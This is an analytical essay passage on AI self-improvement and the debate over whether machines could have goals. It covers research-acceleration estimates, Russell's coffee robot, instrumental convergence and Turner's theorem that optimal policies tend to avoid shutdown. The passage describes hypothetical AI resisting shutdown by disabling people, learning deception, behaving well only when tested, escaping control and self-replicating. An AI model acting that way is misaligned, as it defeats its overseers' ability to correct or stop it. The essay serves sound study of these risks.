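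The first step was to estimate r, the returns to research. Algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, and the leading companies had also been roughly tripling their staff and their computing power for experiments. If effort and efficiency grow equally fast, r is 1.

Across Epoch's data, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training computation grows 2.72-fold (one unit of the natural logarithm). Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in computation, so a 2.72-fold gain in efficiency would also add about 6.5 points.

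Now suppose that a company's research effort grows 2.72-fold. With r = 1, efficiency eventually grows 2.72-fold as well, and its models gain 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must be enough to raise research effort by another factor of 2.72, or one unit on the logarithmic scale. Each point must therefore add at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. If switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the loop would be at the threshold.

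Nobody has measured what a point actually adds, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added

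ln(4) / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, which is well below the threshold. At 15% a point, the 16 points would have multiplied research effort almost twelvefold. (Both percentages are steps on a logarithmic scale. As an ordinary percentage increase, the threshold is closer to 17%, while the 9% hardly changes.)

Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but they stress how uncertain this is. They consider the fourfold gain very likely to be an overestimate. The gain is also only in people's productivity, and research needs chips too. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the 9% falls to about 3%. The two parts of the estimate also don't quite match, because the survey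 appeared with Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The 9% could also be too low for recent points, because it is an average over more than a year and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points and none over the first eight, each recent point would have added 17%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With their other assumptions held fixed, the threshold changes as follows.

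| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research, r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, so the conclusion that the loop was too weak depends on a growth rate that experts disagree widely about. But research effort may recently have grown faster than threefold a year, given how much more computing power OpenAI was using for coding agents. That would lower r and raise the threshold. The assumption that better algorithms are worth as much as more computation is also doubtful, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements help large models more than small ones.

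A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% a point, a 1% rise in efficiency leads to enough extra research to raise efficiency by about another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3%. If these figures were right, AI would more than double the effect of what people put into the research, but progress would still depend on people continuing to put more in.

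### What researchers believe

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

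The researchers agreed less than this suggests. In 16 of the interviews, the researcher also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, which means many of those worried about it weren't sure it would happen. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a machine to do so.

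Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers attributed their confidence to seeing progress first-hand, including progress that critics had called impossible. One academic said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress, so the interviews alone aren't enough to tell whether the company researchers were better informed or more biased.

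The sample isn't representative of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted probably found the subject more important than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. The interviews also took place before most of the growth in AI-written code, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds since.

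On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 other researchers published a joint paper. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible. They write that the gains from automating research had not yet reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. They base this second claim on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it.

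Chan and colleagues also estimate what would happen after full automation. They use figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of these areas, plausible values extend below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's equation. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

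This result depends on a surprisingly high value of λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas one would expect it to less than double because some researchers would duplicate each other's work. With the more usual assumption that λ is 0.6, and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of a year and a half, which is still extraordinarily fast but gives people twice as long to react. Both calculations assume that shortages of chips or data don't slow progress.

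The automated workforce could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level without becoming more expensive to run, and that all the chips are used to run the models, with none left for experiments.

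### Forecasts of automated research

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. He called this a reluctant view. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and an author of both *When AI builds itself* and the joint paper, so these three sources are not independent. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update whose title put the intelligence explosion in 2027.

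Earlier forecasts of acceleration were much more cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines training computation with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. AI could take over all the research without tripling the pace of progress, particularly if chips were the bottleneck, so these numbers conflict with Clark's less than they seem to. They also predate the 2026 figures on AI-written code and AI-led research.

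Chan and colleagues offer a more specific extrapolation, which they call tentative. If the trend in METR's time horizons continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. They assume a doubling about every three months, but the result is similar if the doubling is slower. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 that doubled every four months would reach about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or roughly ten months of full-time work. That is far beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The trend is also based mostly on tasks with clear right answers, so it is weak evidence about when AI will be able to choose research projects as well as people do.

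## The objection that machines have no desires of their own

Faster research would make AI more capable, but it would not by itself determine what AI tries to do. Many critics of the fear of superintelligence argue that even if machines became far more intelligent than people, they would not want to harm or rule anyone. Some say that machines can't be conscious. Others say that the urge to dominate came from evolution, which machines never went through, or that machines are tools whose aims come from people.

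None of these objections counts against the intelligence explosion itself. Good and Chalmers base their arguments on what machines can do, and people can direct a machine without desires to work on its successor.

### Who expected machines to have desires

People who write seriously about the risk usually don't assume that machines will have very human desires. Good asked only that the machine be docile enough, and Bostrom warned against expecting a superintelligence to share human motives. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the idea that AI systems would take revenge for unpaid work, because it assumes humanlike emotions. Machines in films often do have such desires. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the computer HAL kills astronauts to avoid being switched off.

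The critics' objection applies better to Vinge. He wrote that a machine like Good's would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He concludes that the machine would be independent solely because it would be more intelligent. But rabbits didn't build people or influence what people care about, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to hope that a machine would do as its makers wish.

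In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry complains that other warnings also rely on comparisons with evolved animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas, who are at the mercy of a more intelligent species. The comparison shows how badly the weaker side can fare when interests conflict, but it gives no reason to expect a machine's aims to conflict with ours.

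### Searle on consciousness

The philosopher John Searle made the objection from consciousness in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. He writes that superintelligent computers would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*).

Searle had long argued that running a program isn't enough to have a mind. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. People outside think someone in the room understands them, but the man doesn't understand any of the messages.

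In the review, Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. He puts machine computation in the second group. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post that quotes the review at length, includes his pocket calculator example. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really happens in the person's mind. The calculator only undergoes electrical changes, which count as addition because people interpret them that way.

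*John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) reports that Searle finds it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy people on their own, because they have no beliefs, desires or motivations. He accepts that a person could program robots to kill everyone they see. He also agrees that only behaviour matters for computers that fly planes or play chess. But he says that if people fear a malicious machine, the malice has to be real, which requires consciousness.

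Most of the danger doesn't depend on malice, though Searle's objection is a reasonable answer to someone who fears it. Hibbard, a computer scientist, replies that Searle has it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle's own distinction supports this. He accepts that the electrical changes in a computer are real whatever anyone thinks of them, and those changes steer a missile or empty a bank account. If an engineer relies on a calculator's wrong answer, the bridge may collapse whether or not the calculator was really adding. Chalmers had similarly argued in 2010 that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they weren't conscious.

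The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle criticized in the same review, accepted much of Searle's view but was still worried. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that digital systems can't think and are no cleverer than a toaster, but that they outperform people at more and more tasks. He thought the pressing problem was what people's surroundings increasingly enable such systems to do.

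Searle's claim that no computer program could have motives is also hard to establish. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 forum discussion, points out that Searle argues for it by comparing human thought with a spell-checker. The difference between them doesn't show what every possible program must lack. Searle allows that people might one day build a conscious artificial brain, perhaps from different materials. It would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, as an artificial heart duplicates pumping. Consciousness would matter a great deal to whether a machine can suffer or deserve blame, but a machine that isn't conscious could still endanger people.

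### Goals without desires

A chess program can pursue a goal without wanting anything. If its opponent attacks its king, it may move the king, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. If the opponent prevents one defence, the program looks for another. It does this by searching through possible moves and replies, scoring the resulting positions, and picking the move that leads to the best one.

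Dennett called the usual way of predicting such a program the *intentional stance*. It works in three steps:

1. Treat the program as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it should believe about the board and what it should want, given its purpose.
3. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs.

An opponent can predict the program's move this way without knowing anything about its code. Predicting the same move from the electrical states of the circuits would be hopeless in practice.

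One can take this stance towards anything, but often it adds nothing. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is, though everyone already knew it would stay there. Describing a chess program as wanting to win is more useful, because it lets people predict how the program will respond to moves that are new to it.

Dennett holds that something has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts what it does. Searle would say that the method leaves out what makes beliefs and desires real. People can agree on which move the program will play without settling this dispute, and the argument about danger depends only on such predictions.

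In chapter 3 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) build on a similar idea and argue that people can reason about an AI system as though it wants things. Their online supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, uses the example of Deep Blue, which didn't enjoy chess or want to prove itself the best. A rising human player who lost those motives would play much worse, but Deep Blue never needed them. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, called the idea that a machine could beat him ridiculous, partly because he thought machines lacked intuition and imagination. Deep Blue beat him eight years later by a different method. Someone who thinks a machine can't pursue a goal without human desires may be making the same mistake.

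### The drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that machines can have goals in this sense. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state. A thermostat meets this definition when it turns on the heating because a room is too cold. He objects that people imagine the wrong goals for machines.

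Pinker writes in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human intelligence comes with a drive to beat rivals and gather resources because natural selection is competitive. A designed machine could instead resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to cook themselves for people to eat. He compares the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes will start seizing cattle because they have surpassed eagles at flying.

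The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They say that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, AI systems didn't need a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They conclude that even in the worst case, armies of superintelligent robots would remain under human command.

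Their best evidence is that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance and access to mates. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Pinker similarly jokes that women are an advanced form of intelligence without the urge to conquer. Boudry, who repeats the joke in Human Progress, concedes in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others tamper with their goals.

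These examples show that a machine could be highly intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone, but not that it would be harmless. People have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest, mostly for timber and farmland rather than to rule over orangutans. If a powerful machine needed something that people also needed, it could do similar damage without any interest in status.

Language models also have an indirect connection to evolution, because they learn from text written by people. Boudry accepts that such a model can imitate human lying and manipulation even if it has no human motives. He considers this a good reason not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

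### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed when LeCun shared the article online. Russell replied by imagining a simple mathematical model with no evolved drives, in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that would switch off that person.

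Let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. If the robot leaves the person alone, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If it presses the button, it always succeeds. Pressing the button carries no penalty in the model, so the robot does better by pressing it whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. Russell stressed that he had given the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

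LeCun answered that the argument was relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them such objectives without safeguards. He said designers could include safeguards in the objective and add more when they discovered bad behaviour, much as laws and education shape people. He also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, and that if a machine did go wrong, a second machine with similar computing power, designed only to stop it, would win.

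A safeguard does change the result. If pressing the button carries a penalty worth 1,000 coffees, the robot will never press it, because it can gain at most one coffee. But if the penalty covers only the button, the robot still benefits from locking the door so that nobody can reach its switch. The designers need a penalty that covers every harmful way the robot could avoid being switched off, including ways they haven't thought of.

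Russell's example counters the claim that a machine needs an evolved survival instinct to resist people. LeCun's reply holds only if designers get the objective right, or can at least correct it in time.

LeCun also argued that goals adopted only as a means to another goal are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance too. Orangutans do suggest that some intelligent minds don't seek power, but people might build a different kind of mind. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of the subject, complained that the debate was confused. He thought the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best strategy, or that a machine learns to seek it.

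### Selection acting on software

Machines have no evolutionary past, but people select among them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between developers already exposes AI systems to something like natural selection. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that this selection is more like the domestication of animals, because developers decide which systems to keep and build on, and they favour friendly and obedient ones.

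In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry develops this argument with the example of deception. A moth with deceptive markings knows nothing about them, but its genes spread if the markings fool predators. He thinks a language model's deception is only an appearance, because the model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone after release. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

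Drexler's distinction is sound, but selecting parameters can still produce deceptive behaviour. Suppose a system scores higher for a convincing false answer than for admitting that it failed. Training will strengthen whatever led to the false answer. The system doesn't have to care about its own survival for this to happen.

Domestication also works best when breeders can see the trait that matters. The three researchers who warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS* told Boudry that developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. He agrees, and replies that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a dog doesn't usually know when a breeder is testing it, and an AI system might. Developers who select systems for good behaviour in tests may therefore keep some that behave badly elsewhere.

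Boudry and Pinker both accept that real Darwinian competition would change their conclusion. In Human Progress, Boudry describes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's idea of a "Robotic Park", where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry thinks AI systems could also "go feral" if they escaped human control and copied themselves, so he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI. The evolutionary objection therefore holds only as long as people control which systems get copied.

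### Whether people supply the aims

The objection that machines are tools goes further by denying that they have any aims except the ones people give them. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an illusion that distracts from real policy problems. An earlier version, *The Myth of AGI*, traces the fear of AGI to three connected fallacies, one of which is attributing human motives, such as self-preservation, to machines.

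The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a more technical argument in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares. He models computing with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that follows instructions to read its input and memory and produce an output, and has no wants. He grants that simple instructions can lead to behaviour too complex to understand, but says that people shouldn't mistake their own confusion for evidence that a machine has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency.

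Fortnow's readers asked whether brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If brains don't, a system can follow simple rules at one level and have goals at another. A chess program, for example, consists entirely of instructions, and it also tries to checkmate its opponent. Saying that apparent goals come from training doesn't help the objection much. If a system tended to evade its operators, they would have the same problem wherever the tendency came from.

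In 1962, Good answered an older form of the objection, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. He thought this cliché was becoming less convincing, since some programs had already found better proofs than their programmers would have. In a footnote he added that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers didn't fully understand the logic of a decision. He expected such decisions to result from training by reinforcement.

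Modern AI fits Good's description well. Developers choose the data, the training method and what counts as success, but they don't write the instructions that the trained network ends up with. The aim they supply is like a teacher's exam, which pupils may learn to pass without learning the subject.

Fortnow worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much than about AI with hostile aims. Misuse and misplaced trust are real dangers, and neither requires a machine to have desires. But they don't make it less likely that a machine will learn an aim nobody intended.

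### How far "as if" goals reach

Boudry's best argument, in *What Does AI Want?*, is that the word "goal" covers two very different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist from one situation to the next and are tied to a sense of self, while a machine's goals are narrow and depend on the task. A chess program about to deliver checkmate won't resist being switched off, even though that prevents it from winning. A language model does nothing until someone asks it for something.

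The chess program is weaker evidence than it seems. It considers only moves on the board, so it cannot represent the off switch, let alone protect it. Within the game, it will sacrifice any piece except its king to win. An AI agent that can read files and run commands may be able to learn that it is a program and that someone plans to stop it. Whether it then acts on this depends on what it learned in training, which we can't infer from the chess program.

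A goal can also fail to guide a system that can't calculate far enough ahead. In 1996 Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue partly by denying it concrete targets, such as a chance to win material or attack his king. He wrote that the computer then drifted without a plan. This approach did not work against the stronger version that later beat him.

Unstable goals would make long plans much harder. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of sticking to its aim at each step, and one lapse ruins the plan. It would complete a 100-step plan about 37% of the time and a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time. With a 99.9% chance at each step, it would complete the 500-step plan about 61% of the time. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make this improvement because customers want AI that can finish long projects.

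One reader of Boudry's post replied that AI agents already pursue goals over short periods and that these periods are getting longer, and mentioned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. But an agent that works on one task for a week may still drop its goal when the task ends. Boudry recommends designing AI this way, with goals that apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. This would remove much of the danger if developers could reliably train systems to have such goals, but his recommendation doesn't show that they can.

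The AI Futures Project defends talk of AI drives because it helps people predict what AI systems will do. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that such talk assumes each system is a single agent with drives of its own. He thinks a model in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel. Observations could help settle the disagreement. If a system pursues the same unintended outcome across many tasks and settings, the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well and its goals are more than a role. If its apparent aims change with the wording of the request, Krier's description is better. Even then, a system that plays a role only briefly can do harm if it controls something important.

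| Objection | Premise it denies | Risk arguments that need the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Machines aren't conscious (Searle) | A machine can have real desires or malice | Fears of machines that hate people or want revenge |
| Machines didn't evolve (Pinker; Zador and LeCun) | Intelligence brings a drive to survive and dominate | Predictions that AI will want to rule people because it is more intelligent |
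| People supply machines' aims (Mueller, Fortnow, Boudry) | A machine can persistently pursue aims that nobody intended | Arguments that a misaligned AI would carry out long plans against people's wishes |

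## Whether almost any goal would lead a machine to seek power

Russell's coffee robot resisted people only because staying switched on helped it fetch coffee. The broader argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more time, money, computers and influence, so a machine might seek all of these without any human desire for them.

### The argument step by step

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version of this argument in 2008. He expected intelligent systems to preserve themselves, protect their goals from change, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever they were trying to achieve. People often call these tendencies Omohundro's drives, but unlike hunger or fear, they are steps a system would work out to reach its goal. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe his later example of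 a computer told to play chess as well as possible. The computer works out that more computing power would improve its play, that it needs electricity, and that it has to survive.

In 2012 Bostrom divided the idea into two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a goal the system pursues for its own sake. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The word "almost" allows for odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to become less intelligent.

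Bostrom's second claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that certain intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent systems would probably pursue them. His list of these goals resembles Omohundro's but adds better technology. Other writers sum up much of the list as "power", roughly the ability to achieve many different goals.

Staying switched on is the intermediate goal in Russell's example. In his best-known phrase, a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

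The whole argument can be written as five premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and that pursue goals in a wide range of situations.
2. High capability doesn't guarantee good goals, and some of these systems will have final goals that conflict with what people want.
3. For most final goals, it would help to gain power and stay switched on.
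4. These systems will do what helps them achieve their goals, even at people's expense.
5. At least one of them will be able to take control from people.
6. So people will lose control to AI.

None of the premises involves consciousness or an evolved urge to dominate, so Searle's and LeCun's objections on those points don't affect the argument.

The orthogonality thesis supports only the first half of premise 2. It implies that an intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, not that it probably will. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim and then rely on the stronger one. This criticism is fair, since a car can also drive to any address but usually goes where its passengers want. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that people's own values differ, so a machine's goals could differ slightly from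 its makers' without disaster. She notes that AI systems trained on photographs produce convincing faces and rarely omit features such as the nose. They might learn human values about as well. Whether they do depends on how training produces goals, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

### Whether pursuing a goal blindly is stupid

Pinker thinks the usual examples of machines with bad goals are self-refuting. In one, people tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. In another, they ask it to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that people clever enough to build such a system would not hand it control of the world without testing it, and that a system clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand its instructions so badly. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are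 part of intelligence.

Pinker is right that a very intelligent machine would understand what people meant, but it could understand this without having it as its goal. Today's language models can already explain why nobody who asks for a steady water level wants a flooded town. Suppose a controller scores its plans only by how far the water strays from the target level. It would choose a plan that floods the town and keeps the water within 1 cm of the target over one that spares the town but lets the level stray by 10 cm. It has no conflicting goals to balance, because its designers gave the town no weight. A more intelligent controller with the same scoring rule would make the same choice, though it would predict the flood more accurately.

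Russell gives much the same answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had given it without understanding the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well but have no reason to avoid them if its designers left them out of the objective. He says that social media algorithms have already learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. On his account, nobody needed to ask for manipulation, because the objective rewarded clicks.

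Pinker also trusts the safety culture that has cut deaths from accidents in advanced societies by more than 95%. Russell replies that advanced societies also produced Chernobyl, and that a safety culture works by having people point out how things could fail. Testing would probably reveal the dam controller's flaw the first time someone simulated a storm. It would be less reliable against a machine that behaves well until it finds a strategy the testers never imagined. Russell therefore wants designers to stop building machines that optimise a fixed objective. His argument applies most strongly to such machines and less to a system that keeps consulting people about what they want.

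### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that superintelligent AI will escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

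Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary, greatly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the argument for danger, the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently couldn't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and exclude the third.

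They argue that a program that can't think beyond the Go board is no threat to humanity, but one that can think about the wider world should also be able to ask whether winning is worth pursuing. They compare the first to a foot soldier who follows orders and the second to a general who keeps reconsidering what the problem is.

The comparison undermines their point. Their general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. She thinks far more broadly than the soldier but has the same final goal. In the same way, a Go program could discover the off switch while searching for ways to win, without ever finding a reason to change that goal.

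The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that it would often change that goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would keep its goal. He allows for exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine switched, and promised a mountain of paperclips if it did, switching would produce more paperclips.

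In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require a machine to protect its goals in this way.

Häggström also says the Go program could consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but would judge it false, because it would take "better" to mean "wins more games". But a program that understood human language would know that people mean something else by "better". A stronger reply is that the program could agree that breaking a promise is wrong in the human sense, and still break it. Similarly, a historian can understand exactly what a medieval knight considered shameful without feeling any need to avoid it.

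Müller and Cannon answer that this possibility needs defending, because philosophers such as Kant held that someone who really knows what is right has a motive to do it. If Kant was right about every possible mind, a superintelligent machine might conclude that its goal is bad and abandon it. Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could lead a machine to do this. But relying on such truths would be a gamble. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position.

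They also accept that very capable instrumental AI could cause serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly, so they mainly criticize the argument that the danger would come through superintelligence. But an intelligence explosion only requires machines to be very good at AI research. A machine could have that ability, and be good at evading control, without considering whether its goals were worthwhile.

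### A theorem about staying switched on

Alex Turner's mathematical theory makes the argument about the off switch more precise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. The paper examines which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

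Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off for good or stay on. Being switched off leads to one end state, O. Staying on lets the machine choose among three end states, A, B and C, and it remains forever in the one it chooses. The machine maximizes only its average reward in the long run, so only the end state matters.

Suppose also that the value of each end state is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. Nothing distinguishes the four states in advance, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Staying on is the right choice if the best state is A, B or C, which has a probability of 3/4. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

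The theorem doesn't require random values. If the four end states are given the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them, and O gets the 4 in six. Staying on is best in the other 18, three times as many. The theorem uses a similar count for any reward function, based on the ways of rearranging its values among the states. It guarantees that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, separate set, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

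Turner and colleagues define power as the average, over many reward functions, of how well the machine could do from a given state. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value is 1/2 for O and 3/4 for the best of A, B and C, so staying on gives the machine more power. They apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts can end the game by catching the player. Most reward functions that could replace the game's scoring would make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of different outcomes.

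The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The machine acts optimally. Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman systems rarely do so in complex settings, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.
- The environment has finitely many states, and the machine always knows which one it is in.
- The larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. Irregular randomness in the environment can prevent this.
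- The machine cares about average reward over an unlimited future. A machine that cares mostly about the next hour might have no reason to avoid shutdown.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Real designers try to choose good rewards, and could give the highest value to switching off when asked. Turner and colleagues accept this but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking.

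Whether shutdown is permanent also matters. Turner and colleagues prove that two states give a sufficiently patient machine almost equal power if it can move from either one to the other in a single step with certainty. A machine certain that its operators would soon switch it back on would therefore lose very little power by letting them switch it off.

Turner later softened his description of an early result linking power to optimal behaviour, after realising that part of the link was true almost by definition. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that gaining power is not always the best way to achieve a goal. In one case it gives, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

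Most goals can lead a machine to choose the option that gives it less power. Suppose a long route leads to A, B or C, a short route leads only to A or B, and the machine prefers to arrive sooner. If the value of each outcome is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the long route gives the machine more power, because the best of three values averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. But the machine takes the long route only when C is best, which happens a third of the time.

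The theorem doesn't show that others lose power when a machine seeks it. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

### Having power and pursuing it

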